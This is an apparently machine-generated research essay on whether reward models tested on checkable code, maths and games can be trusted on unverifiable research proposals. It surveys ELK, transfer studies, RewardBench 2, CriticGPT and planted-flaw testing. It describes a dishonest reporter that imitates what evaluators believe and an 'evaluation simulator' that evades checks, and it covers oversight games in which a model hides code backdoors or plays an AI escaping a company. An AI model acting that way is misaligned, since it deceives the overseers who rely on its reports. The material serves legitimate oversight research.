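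Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each position in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* works out and reports what a person watching the footage would believe. The training examples are simple scenes in which the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers. After a theft that leaves no trace on camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

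Christiano and colleagues assume perfect training labels, which favours the direct translator. If people mislabel some scenes, the human simulator fits the labels better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to judging code. Suppose an engineer labels a training set of programs as correct or incorrect without making a mistake. A model trained on these labels might learn to predict whether a program is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only on programs with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice, which the training set can't include with correct labels. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method may produce a system that imitates the evaluator if it looks only at behaviour and doesn't favour any one system over others that perform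 equally well in training. This holds even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, as long as they make mistakes on some other cases. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable system imitates the evaluator.

Hidden checkers help rule out the human simulator because they can catch errors that people miss. Leike's suggestion of planting flaws and discarding those that people find unaided also helps, because it leaves only cases on which the human simulator fails. But a reward model could instead match the checker wherever a checker works and match human opinion everywhere else. Friedl and colleagues use the term *evaluation simulator* to cover evaluators of any kind, human or not. A better checker leaves fewer cases on which an evaluation simulator would be wrong, but it never rules one out on cases that no checker reaches.

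### How much a passed test shifts the odds

By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If the direct translator and the human simulator are both certain to pass a test, the ratio is 1, so passing any number of such tests leaves the odds unchanged.

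Tests can separate hypotheses that predict different pass rates. Suppose one hypothesis is that the reward model responds to whether programs work, and would judge 99% of test pairs correctly. The other is that it responds to whether programs look tidy. Because tidy programs usually work, that model would judge 95% correctly. If the reward model passes 100 independent tests in a row, the ratio is

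$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.95}\right)^{100} \approx 62$$

A model with a 99% chance of passing each test has a 37% chance of passing all 100, while a model with a 95% chance of passing each test has only a 0.6% chance. Someone who began with even odds between the two should therefore favour the 99% model by 62 to 1 after a perfect score. With one failure among the 100, the ratio drops to about 12 to 1.

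A few well-chosen tests can provide stronger evidence than 100 ordinary ones. Suppose the laboratory picks pairs in which the tidier program is the broken one, and a model that responds to tidiness gets only 20% of them right. Each pass then multiplies the odds that the model being tested responds to correctness instead by nearly 5, and three passes multiply them by about 121. A tester who suspects a shortcut should look for checkable cases where it fails.

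The figure of 62 also depends on the tests being independent. If the 100 pairs are ten variations on each of ten programs, and the reward model gets either all or none of each program's variations right, the pairs amount to only ten tests and the ratio falls to about 1.5. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a larger version of this mistake, in which ten papers each give evidence that a new AI system is safe but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Together the papers look like strong evidence, but if the theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten fails. Tests in code, mathematics and games may have the same weakness if they all rely on answers that are short and definite.

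### Does training favour the right one?

If a good test result is equally likely from the direct translator and the human simulator, confidence in the direct translator has to come from the odds before the test. One reason to favour it is that gradient descent reaches some of the rules that fit the data more easily than others, and the network already contains what it learned earlier. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues assumes a training method with no bias between equally capable systems, but real methods are biased. It shows only that training may produce the evaluation simulator, not how likely that is.

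Christiano and colleagues take this reply seriously because a penalty on complexity might favour the direct translator. The human simulator must contain a model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But they object that the dictionary grows with the predictor, while the size of the human simulator depends only on how complicated people are. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, translating its state into "two people are in the room" may be more complex than imitating a person. The argument from simplicity therefore works for small predictors but may fail for large ones.

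They find more promise in a penalty on computing time. The predictor has already worked out what happened in the vault, so the direct translator can reuse that work, while the human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude. This advantage disappears if the training scenes are so simple that imitating a person takes little computation, but they couldn't rule out a training set hard enough to preserve it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could get around this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a person would believe.

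None of this shows that training would produce the human simulator. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that some method solves the problem even in the worst case.

The way reward models are trained gives reasons to expect that a good test result will transfer and reasons to expect that it won't. Large language models learn a lot about code and science before they are trained to score responses, which should help them judge whether a response is right. But they learn it by predicting text that people wrote, so they also become good at predicting what people will say and approve of. Burns and colleagues found signs of both in their weak-to-strong experiments, where student models outperformed their weaker teachers but often began to copy their mistakes.

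Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested how much the choice among rules depends on details of design. They compared two types of reward model. An *explicit* reward model adds a small layer to a language model that turns its internal representation of a response into a score. An *implicit* reward model has no extra layer, and its score is

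$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

which is high when training has made the language model $\pi$ more likely to produce response $y$ than the original model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ was. The team trained both types from the same six language models, with the same loss and the same dataset of preferences, so that only the method of calculating the score differed.

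The two types nevertheless made different errors on unfamiliar cases. The explicit models usually did better on responses that the team had paraphrased or translated, and on ordinary test cases like those in training. The implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new subjects. Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to the implicit models' reliance on particular words. Raising an implicit model's score for one response may leave unchanged, or even lower, its score for a paraphrase of that response.

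Razin and colleagues also refuted other researchers' suggestion that an implicit reward model, because it generates responses, has to learn to produce correct answers before it can recognise them. They trained implicit and explicit reward models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit models couldn't produce a single valid route, but they recognised valid routes in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit models.

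These results support the premise of the simplicity reply, since training clearly favours some rules over others that fit the same data. But they weaken its conclusion, because a small change in design altered which rule the model learned, the better design depended on the kind of shift, and a plausible explanation of the cause was wrong. All the experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters on tasks with known answers or recorded preferences, so they don't show which rule a much larger model would apply to a research proposal.

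If simplicity justifies odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the direct translator over its rival, and both would pass every checkable test, the odds are still 9 to 1 after testing. All the confidence in the direct translator over its rival then comes from the simplicity argument. The tests help only by ruling out worse candidates that fail on checkable cases.

### What knowledge of causes adds

Knowing why a reward model errs can justify conclusions that its error rate alone can't. The theory of *transportability* by the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim sets out when this works. In Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, the starting point is a medical trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If age changes how people respond to the treatment, and a person of a given age responds alike in both cities,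 the effect in New York is

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

The first factor is the effect of treatment $x$ on outcome $y$ for people of age $z$ in Los Angeles, and the second is the share of New Yorkers who are that age. The laboratory used the same reweighting for long and short programs.

In another version of the example, nobody has recorded people's ages, only their language skills, which don't affect the treatment but vary with age. Skills differ between the cities. If they differ because New Yorkers are older, the Los Angeles result needs correcting. If ages are the same in both cities and New Yorkers merely learn languages younger, the result applies unchanged. The recorded data can be identical in both situations, so the data alone can't show whether a correction is needed. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is a causal rather than a statistical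 notion.

A reward model's length-by-length error rates raise the same difficulty. The laboratory found 2% errors on short programs and 14% on long ones. Length itself may cause the errors. Or the reward model may err 18% of the time on programs that use unfamiliar software libraries and 2% of the time on the rest, with unfamiliar libraries appearing in three quarters of the long programs in the test and none of the short ones. Both explanations fit these error rates exactly. But for new short programs that all use unfamiliar libraries, reweighting by length predicts 2% errors, while the second explanation predicts 18%.

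The laboratory can settle this by testing the model on checkable cases, using short programs with unfamiliar libraries and long programs with familiar ones. Evidence from inside the model, such as which internal features drive its score, also bears on the question.

Pearl and Bareinboim record such knowledge in a *selection diagram*, which has arrows from causes to effects and a marker pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. Leaving out a marker means assuming that the mechanism is the same. If every variable has a marker, no mechanism can be assumed to be shared, so no result carries over. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) give an algorithm that uses the diagram to decide whether an effect can carry over and, if it can, produces the formula for doing so.

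Some statisticians think this theory adds less than its inventors believe. Andrew Gelman of Columbia University objected in a review titled *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019) that statisticians already dealt with such problems using regression models with interactions, multilevel models and poststratification (reweighting by population groups). He is right that the New York formula is familiar to statisticians, but someone still has to choose which groups to weight by, and in the language example that choice depends on causes that the data don't show.

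A selection diagram for the laboratory's problem shows where transfer is most doubtful. The reward model scores programs and proposals using the same network and parameters, so the scoring mechanism needs no marker. The mechanism that makes a response good does need one, because a proposal's success, unlike a program's, depends on facts about AI models that the text doesn't contain. Testing the reward model on more programs doesn't measure how well it has learned those facts.

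The diagram changes if the laboratory uses the reward model only to check whether a proposal's conclusion follows from its stated premises. That depends only on the text, much as a program's correctness does, so leaving out the marker is more reasonable here. The laboratory could then test the reward model on arguments with known logical gaps and use it to reject proposals that contradict themselves, while people judge which of the remaining studies would work.

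## Do results in mathematics, code and games predict results in other fields?

If Pearl and Bareinboim are right, a reward model's accuracy should carry over best to tasks it can judge in the same way, from the text alone. Researchers have measured how far results carry over from mathematics, code and games to other fields. This requires a verdict on every answer in the new field, so most of them used questions with known answers, such as those on a law exam. In a few experiments, an AI judge supplied the verdicts, and its own accuracy is uncertain. None of the studies measured accuracy on tasks that nobody can check.

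### From mathematics to law

Most process reward models are trained on mathematics. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models can also judge reasoning in other subjects. A small language model wrote step-by-step solutions to 2,059 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro, a college-level exam benchmark, and the solutions' final answers were checked against the answer key.

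The team combined 16 solutions per question into one answer. Plain majority voting returns the most common answer and uses no reward model. Weighted voting multiplies each vote by the reward model's score for that solution, which is the score of its weakest step. Suppose 7 of the 16 solutions answer A and 6 answer B. Majority voting returns A. If the reward model's scores average 0.3 for the A solutions and 0.6 for the B solutions, weighted voting returns B, by 3.6 to 2.1. Weighting helps only if the reward model tends to score correct solutions above wrong ones, so the gain over majority voting indicates how well it judges that subject.

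| Subject | Majority voting (% correct) | Gain with Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM | Gain with Math-Shepherd | Gain with VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | +4.8 | +1.7 | +6.5 |
| Physics | 58.5 | +2.9 | +3.3 | +6.3 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | +2.0 | +1.5 | +7.5 |
| Computer science | 55.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +2.8 |
| Law | 35.9 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +7.9 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | +0.3 | −0.1 | +4.3 |
| History | 49.2 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +1.5 |

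Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM and Math-Shepherd learned only from mathematics. They helped in mathematics, physics and chemistry and did little elsewhere. Across the nine subjects furthest from mathematics, five such reward models gained between 0.1 and 0.9 points on average. The figures for single subjects are rough, because each rests on about 150 questions. The law test had 145, so Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM's gain there amounts to half a question. (The paper's abstract credits it with 1.3 points in law, but the detailed results give that figure to Math-Shepherd.)

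A shortage of correct answers among the 16 solutions in law does not explain the small gains. Such a shortage would have limited any reward model, but VersaPRM, the team's own reward model, gained 7.9 points from the same solutions.

VersaPRM's success isn't evidence of transfer, though, because the team took a reward model trained on mathematics and trained it further on labelled solutions to 5,750 other MMLU-Pro questions from across the subjects. It had therefore already learned from law questions with known answers. A laboratory that wants to rank research proposals has no comparable questions with known answers to train on.

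The mathematics models did worse when the team picked the highest-scoring solution instead of weighting votes. With this method, they failed to beat majority voting outside mathematics, even in the group of subjects that includes physics and chemistry. This matters for training, where there are no votes to weight.

### From mathematics to code

Reward models trained on mathematics do much better on programs. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two process reward models from the same 72-billion-parameter language model, one on mathematics and the other on code. Three other models wrote several programs for each problem in four coding benchmarks, and each reward model picked the program it scored highest. Unit tests checked whether that program worked.

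Averaged over 12 combinations of program-writing model and benchmark, a single attempt solved 58.8% of the problems and majority voting solved 60.8%. Picking an attempt with the reward model trained on code solved 62.6%, and picking with the one trained on mathematics solved 63.6%. The mathematics-trained reward model did better than the code-trained one in eight combinations, worse in two and the same in two.

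The comparison may be biased toward the mathematics model, because its training data drew on a collection of steps that people had labelled, while a language model labelled the steps for the code model. Better code labels might have produced a better code model. But the mathematics model also beat majority voting in 11 of the 12 combinations, and that result doesn't depend on the code model.

Chen and colleagues looked for what mathematics and code have in common. They measured which of a language model's weights responded most strongly to each answer, then compared the patterns across the two fields. The patterns were more alike for answers that the reward models had picked (30.95 on the paper's scale) than for unselected answers (26.75). In one example, passages in which the writer goes back and rethinks got high scores. Rethinking may be a sign of careful work in both fields, but it is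 a feature of style, and a policy can learn to produce it without getting more answers right.

Mathematics is probably closer to code than to law, because a judge can check a line of algebra or a loop in a program using the problem, the earlier steps and a fixed set of rules. To check the claim that a contract had to be in writing, a judge needs to know the law of the place where the parties signed it, which the solution may not contain. This difference could make $\lambda$ large in the domain-adaptation bound, since a rule can check derivations well without using any knowledge of law.

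Two results from Zeng and colleagues support this explanation. The mathematics models gained only 0.3 points on computer science exam questions, although mathematics transferred well to writing programs. So whether the judge has to recall facts seems to matter more than which field the question comes from. The team also found that a multi-subject reward model did worse when built from a language model specialised in mathematics, which they attribute to that model's limited general knowledge.

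Law exams are still an easier case than research proposals, because legal experts know the answers and have written about them at length.

### Judging coherence instead of facts

If a reward model transfers poorly because it lacks knowledge of the new field, it might do better by checking only whether each step follows from the one before. *ContextPRM* (2025) tested this idea. It kept VersaPRM's training solutions and starting model, but its reward model saw only the question, the previous step and the current step, whereas VersaPRM saw all the earlier steps. It also had GPT-4o-mini relabel the data, checking for non-sequiturs, contradictions and irrelevant detours as well as factual errors. GPT-4o-mini found a mistake in 25% of the solutions that the original labels had marked as entirely correct.

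On the nine subjects furthest from mathematics, the new reward model beat majority voting by 6.5 points, compared with 2.2 for VersaPRM and about 0.5 for the models trained only on mathematics. In mathematics, it scored 2.2 points below VersaPRM. This test also used the answer key as the ground truth. Comparisons between the two papers are rough, because Zeng and colleagues had measured a gain of 3.3 points for VersaPRM on the same nine subjects, rather than 2.2.

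Each change alone added about one point or less to VersaPRM's result, and the two together added 4.3. The Beihang team concludes that the reward model learned a general sense of logical flow. But the labels it was trained on also marked factual errors as bad steps, and some of the errors it detected best are factual. On an exam question about which vitamin the body needs for a process that breaks down fatty acids, one solution gave biotin instead of the correct answer, riboflavin. VersaPRM scored the false step 0.98 out of 1, and the new model scored it 0.01. The step follows logically from the question, so catching the error took knowledge of biochemistry. Some of the 6.5 points may therefore come from stricter labels and better use of knowledge the model already had.

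The team's single-subject experiments, which trained each reward model on one subject and tested it on all of them, are better evidence of transfer. Training on psychology produced an average gain of 3.6 points, philosophy 3.4, physics 1.7 and history 1.2. The psychology and philosophy models both did better than VersaPRM, which was trained on the full mixture and gained 2.7 by the same measure. The single-subject models had seen no labelled solutions from most of the subjects on which they succeeded, and a laboratory facing a new field is in the same situation.

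However, the questions in every subject came from one multiple-choice exam, and the same small model wrote all the solutions. A proposal for a study of honesty differs from an exam answer in format, length and authorship as well as subject. The results still give some support to using a tested reward model to look for gaps in a proposal's argument.

### Benchmark scores in several domains

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,865 requests in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (answering the user's question) and ties (questions with several equally good answers). In every domain except ties, the reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

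The source of ground truth varied by domain. Short programs checked whether responses obeyed instructions such as avoiding the letter "u". People verified every mathematics and safety item. For factuality, two language models had to agree on which response was accurate, so those labels may contain errors that both models make.

A reward model's mathematics score only weakly predicts its scores in other domains. Of the 21 top models that Malik and colleagues list, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest mathematics score (89.8%) and the lowest focus score (80.5%). Training data can also change one ability while barely affecting another. The team trained reward models from the same language model on two collections of preferences. The best models from the two collections scored 62.3% and 60.7% in mathematics, a difference of three questions, but 71.3% and 93.7% in focus, and 74.3% and 62.9%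 in factuality.

Malik and colleagues then tested whether benchmark scores predict useful work. A language model wrote 16 responses to each request in seven other test suites, and each of 113 reward models selected the one it scored highest. The reward models' average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the responses they selected. Scores in the mathematics domain were an especially strong predictor of results in mathematics and programming, which fits the findings of Chen and colleagues. Scores in the focus and ties domains were weaker predictors. Six of the seven suites have checkable answers, and the other, AlpacaEval 2, uses an AI judge, so the correlation mostly reflects transfer from one set of checkable tasks to another.

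A few very bad models can raise a correlation. Malik and colleagues report results for 17 reward models, three of which they deliberately trained on reversed preferences. The correlation is about 0.92 across all 17 but about 0.66 without those three. The benchmark reliably separates broken reward models from decent ones, but it is less reliable at ranking the decent ones, which is what a developer usually needs to do.

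The prediction failed for some reward models when the team used them to train a policy. The policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. Reward models built from the same family of language models as the policy, and trained on matching data, scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on the benchmark, and training against them raised the policy's average to between 59.5 and 60.7. Three reward models built from a different relative of Llama 3.1 scored higher on the benchmark, between 69.4 and 72.9, and picked better responses than the other 14, but training against them raised the average only to between 54.5 and 56.4.

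A reward model can test well and still fail in training, and shared lineage is one factor the test score doesn't capture. The team also found that reward models slightly favour text written by their own family of language models. They advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model within their own setup instead of using the model itself. On this evidence, the recipe may work in a new setup even if the finished reward model doesn't.

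### Policies trained in one field

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a policy's gains from training on checkable tasks spread to other fields. They compared 18 openly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning on 16 benchmarks covering mathematics, code, medicine, law, finance and the checking of factual claims, all with known answers. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 points in the fields that the training had covered and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

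Results varied widely between models. One mathematics model gained 5.1 points in mathematics and 1.7 elsewhere, while one coding model gained 30.1 points in its own field and lost 23.3 outside it. If all 18 models count equally, that coding model accounts for 1.3 points of the 3.19-point average.

The 18 models had different training methods and often mixed data, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-heavy fields. Training on mathematics helped with code and vice versa, but neither reliably helped with law, finance or medicine. Training on knowledge-heavy fields carried over better to mathematics and code than to other knowledge-heavy fields. The pattern held when the team changed the training algorithm, the length of training and the starting model.

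In one of Yin and colleagues' eight runs, training on mathematics raised the model's win rate in conversation from 4.3% to 29.9%. This result alone seems to show the opposite, but the eight runs together do not. "Web questions" in the table are questions from many subjects, mostly scientific, that have reference answers.

| Training requests | Source of the reward | MATH500 (% correct) | AlpacaEval 2 (% of comparisons won) |
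|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Web questions | Checker | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Half web questions, half conversation | Checker for web questions, reward model for conversation | 77.6 | 43.6 |
| Half mathematics, half conversation | Checker for mathematics, reward model for conversation | 81.0 | 46.5 |
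| Half mathematics, half conversation | Reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

All eight policies improved on the untrained model's 71.6% in mathematics, and their scores were within 3.4 points of each other. Their conversation scores ranged from 29.9% to 61.2%, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.08. Differences of two or three points on a test of 500 problems may be due to chance, so a developer who saw only the mathematics scores would have had almost no basis for picking the best policy for conversation.

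The conversation scores depend on an AI judge, and Yin and colleagues checked them with a second one, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The win rates of the three policies they rejudged fell from 29.9%, 35.1% and 61.2% to 8.9%, 11.4% and 21.9%. The order stayed the same, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the win rates themselves. Both judges could still share a bias. The reward model learned from human preferences, which judges of this kind also try to predict, so the policies trained against it may have had an advantage on this test that has little to do with the quality of their answers.

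The two studies probably got different results because they started with different kinds of models. Yin and colleagues began with a model that had never learned to hold a conversation, so almost any training could teach it to give complete, orderly answers. Hu and colleagues began with models that already followed instructions, which left less of this easy improvement to make. On graduate-level science questions, where knowledge matters more, Yin and colleagues' model scored 43.4% both before and after training on mathematics with a checker, which agrees with the result of Hu and colleagues.

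### Overseers in four games

Games are attractive tests because the rules usually determine who won. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used four games to study whether a weaker AI system can oversee a stronger one. Language models played the overseer and its opponent.

- In Mafia, five villagers talk and vote to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them. The villagers are the overseers.
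- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question with a known answer, and the overseer decides which is right.
- In Backdoor Code, the opponent alters a program so that it passes its original tests but gives a wrong result on one chosen input. The overseer has to notice.
- In Wargames, the opponent plays an AI system trying to escape from a company, and the overseer tries to stop it. A third model narrates the story and decides whether the escape succeeded.

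The team measured strength with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means 10-to-1 odds of winning. A model's general rating came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. For each game, the team estimated how a model's rating as overseer or opponent rises with its general rating. They used these estimates to calculate the overseer's chance of success against an opponent whose general rating was 400 points higher. They allowed the overseer to work in stages where that helped, first overseeing a slightly stronger model that then oversees the next, and counted the oversight as successful only if every stage succeeded.

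| Game | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap | Who improves more as models get stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Debate | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Opponent |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Overseer |

The same gap in capability produced success rates that differ by a factor of more than five, mostly because the games have different rules. A judge who tosses a coin wins half the debates, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing, while a random overseer almost never wins the other games. Debate therefore looks safest in the table, although the overseer's judgement contributes almost nothing to its score.

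The other three rates are similar, but the underlying trends run in opposite directions. Suppose both sides gain 400 points of general ability. If this raises only the overseer's rating in the game by 400, the overseer's odds improve tenfold. If it raises only the opponent's rating by 400, they get ten times worse. Wargames is closer to the first case and Backdoor Code to the second, so a laboratory that had tested its overseer on only one of them could reach the wrong conclusion about stronger models. Even within Debate, better models were better judges on three sets of questions but made little difference on a fourth.

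The games may also measure something other than oversight. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents won more often because their altered programs more often worked as intended. Once a backdoor worked, a stronger model was no better at hiding it. In Wargames, the ground truth is the narrator's opinion. The overseers were language models following instructions and had not been trained as reward models. The success rates come from fitted lines, not from counts of games at that exact gap. The wide differences between games are therefore more informative than any single rate.

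### When the reward model has the answer

Reward models work across many fields if they are given the right answer. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a question, an expert's reference answer and the end of a policy's response, and asked only whether the response matched the reference. They tried this on school mathematics and on college exam questions from at least 48 subjects, including law, medicine and economics. They converted the exam questions from multiple choice to open-ended by removing the wrong options.

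Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o, gave nearly the same verdicts. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was above 0.86 in mathematics and above 0.88 on the college questions. Agreement did not fall on the wider range of subjects, whereas the reward models trained on mathematics in Zeng and colleagues' experiments lost most of their value outside it. Two models can agree and both be wrong, but in a later version of the paper Su and colleagues (2026) report that strong language models also agree closely with human evaluators when the models have a reference answer.

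The method was also useful in training. A rule-based checker suits only some of these questions, since 45.4% of the multi-subject questions and 60.3% of the mathematics problems have a single number or term as the answer. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model to imitate the larger model's verdicts, then used it to train a policy of the same size. In the 2026 version, the policy beat Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model ten times larger, by 8.6%, and its gains carried over to seven benchmarks unlike its training data.

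Giving the judge a reference answer removes the part of judging that varies between fields. To judge a medical answer, a model no longer has to know medicine, only to recognise that "high blood pressure" and "hypertension" mean the same thing, and a model that reads well can do this in any subject.

To produce training labels for VersaPRM, Zeng and colleagues had a large language model find the first bad step in each solution, giving it the correct answer and definitions of good and bad steps. They checked a sample by hand and agreed with 83% of its verdicts that a solution was sound. When they removed both the answer and the definitions and reran the model on the same solutions, agreement on that group fell to 7%. The missing answer may not account for the whole drop, but they consider the answer essential context.

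A research proposal has no reference answer. Two excellent proposals for studying a model's honesty might share no methods, measurements or predictions, so even an expert's favourite would be a poor answer key for grading the others.

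## Are planted flaws a fair stand-in for real ones?

A research proposal has no reference answer, but a tester can add an error to one and see whether a reward model scores the altered version lower. This gives a detection rate for planted errors. The rate for errors that proposals already contain can be very different, even if the reward model finds each kind of error equally well in both settings, because the mix of kinds can differ.

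Suppose a judge finds 90% of local flaws, which sit in a single line or sentence, and 30% of diffuse flaws, which a reader notices only by comparing distant parts of the work. Local flaws are easier to plant, so 80% of the planted flaws are local. In real work, only 30% are. The detection rates are

$$\text{planted: } 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78 \qquad \text{real: } 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.48$$

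The tester reports 78% for a judge that misses more than half of the real flaws. If $p$ and $q$ are the shares of local flaws among planted and real ones, and $d_L$ and $d_D$ are the judge's detection rates for local and diffuse flaws, the test overstates the real rate by

$$(p - q)(d_L - d_D)$$

which here is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 points. The error disappears only if the two mixes match or the judge finds both kinds equally often.

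A tester who knew the mix of real flaws could reweight the results, as the laboratory did for long and short programs. But people learn about real flaws by finding them, and they find some kinds more easily than others. If reviewers find each kind of flaw as often as the judge does, then out of 100 real flaws they will find 27 local and 21 diffuse ones, and conclude that 56% of real flaws are local. Reweighting to that mix gives a detection rate of 64%, which is still 16 points too high.

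### Error seeding in software

Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1970s, when Harlan Mills of IBM proposed estimating the number of bugs in a program by adding some known ones. If testers find $s$ of the $S$ seeded bugs and also find $n$ real ones, the estimated number of real bugs is

$$N = \frac{nS}{s}$$

Suppose an engineer seeds a program with 100 bugs, and testers find 78 of them along with 39 real bugs. Assuming the testers find real bugs at the same 78% rate, the program started with an estimated 50 real bugs, and 11 remain. But if they found only 48% of the real bugs, it started with about 81, and about 42 remain.

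Mutation testing extends this idea by making many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a deleted statement or a "less than" turned into "less than or equal to". Engineers then rate a test suite by how many of these mutants it catches. In 2014, René Just and colleagues compared mutants with 357 bugs that developers had found and fixed in five open-source programs (*Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*). Test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real bugs. For 73% of the real bugs, the tests that exposed the bug also exposed mutants that the earlier tests had missed. For 17%, mostly bugs that involved a change of algorithm or the deletion of code, no mutant was an adequate substitute.

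This is fairly good support for using planted bugs, with two reservations. Just and colleagues studied tests that run a program, whereas a reward model usually only reads it. Their real bugs were also ones that developers had found, so the comparison left out bugs that nobody had noticed.

### Bugs written by contractors

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues had to decide whether to trust planted bugs when they built CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that criticizes code. The contractors who planted the bugs had to get them past an AI critic, and the team twice replaced that critic with a newer one. The team did not strictly enforce this rule, but bugs written this way were still noticeably harder for both the researchers and the models to find.

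The team also collected real bugs from answers that a contractor had marked down in ordinary work while pointing out a clear fault. A model had made these bugs, but they were easier to find than average because someone had already caught each one. The planted bugs were harder to find and more severe, but no model had made them, so neither set was a fair sample of the bugs in ChatGPT's code.

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On real bugs, other contractors preferred its criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. But its advantage over ordinary ChatGPT was larger on planted bugs than on real ones, at least before the team added a search step that chooses among many drafts. The critic had learned in training to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. This is worse than a distorted score,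 because a tester can reweight a score afterwards.

Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both planted and real bugs than critics whose training included planted bugs. The team suspects this was because contractors often disagreed about which criticism was better when they hadn't been told where the bug was.

Another experiment in the same paper used real errors and a reliable checker. The team took hard competition problems with test suites and sampled many ChatGPT solutions until it had pairs in which one solution passed and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Criticisms from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them. The team used only one criticism per solution and thinks more computing time might change the result. Still, a critic that was good at finding bugs people had planted was of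 little use for finding bugs in a model's own attempts at hard problems.

The most encouraging result came from ordinary ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". Where CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the criticism, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without criticisms, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. These flaws occurred naturally, in a field the critic had hardly trained on. But the 24% applies only to answers the critic had flagged, and a persuasive criticism may have swayed some reviewers. The figure measures how often the critic's complaints held up and doesn't show how many flaws it missed.

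McAleese and colleagues listed the planted bugs as a key limitation of their work because their distribution was "quite different" from that of natural model errors. They suggested training models to plant errors instead, which they expected to look more like an assistant's usual mistakes. Most later studies have used AI systems to plant the errors.

### Spotting the edit instead of the flaw

A judge can also pass a planted-flaw test by noticing the edit, as a listener pointed out at a talk by Jan Leike. Leike replied that the flawed responses should ideally come from a natural distribution. Another listener asked whether the planted flaws in his summary experiment were less subtle than those in AI-written summaries. Leike agreed that people tend to plant flaws that aren't hard to find, which confounds the comparison.

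McAleese and colleagues looked for signs of editing by training classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, so the edits had no obvious giveaway. Larger models did better, which could mean either that they understood the bugs or that they picked up fainter traces of editing. On the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. At least in those cases, the critics weren't relying on whatever the classifier had learned to spot.

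A more direct control is to make harmless edits as well. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, did this with AI agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated hospital record system. Starting from 193 runs that two automatic checks had found correct, the study produced 416 copies, each with one clinical error, such as a tenfold overdose or an order for the wrong patient. Another 60 copies had changes that made no clinical difference, such as reordered fields or a trailing zero after a number. Six language models judged every run separately. The score for each judge was

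$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{flags the faulty run}) - \Pr(\text{flags the correct run it came from})$$

The harmless edits had little effect on the judges, so editing alone doesn't explain the judges' success. But these edits were very small, and a deleted step may leave a more noticeable gap than a reordered field.

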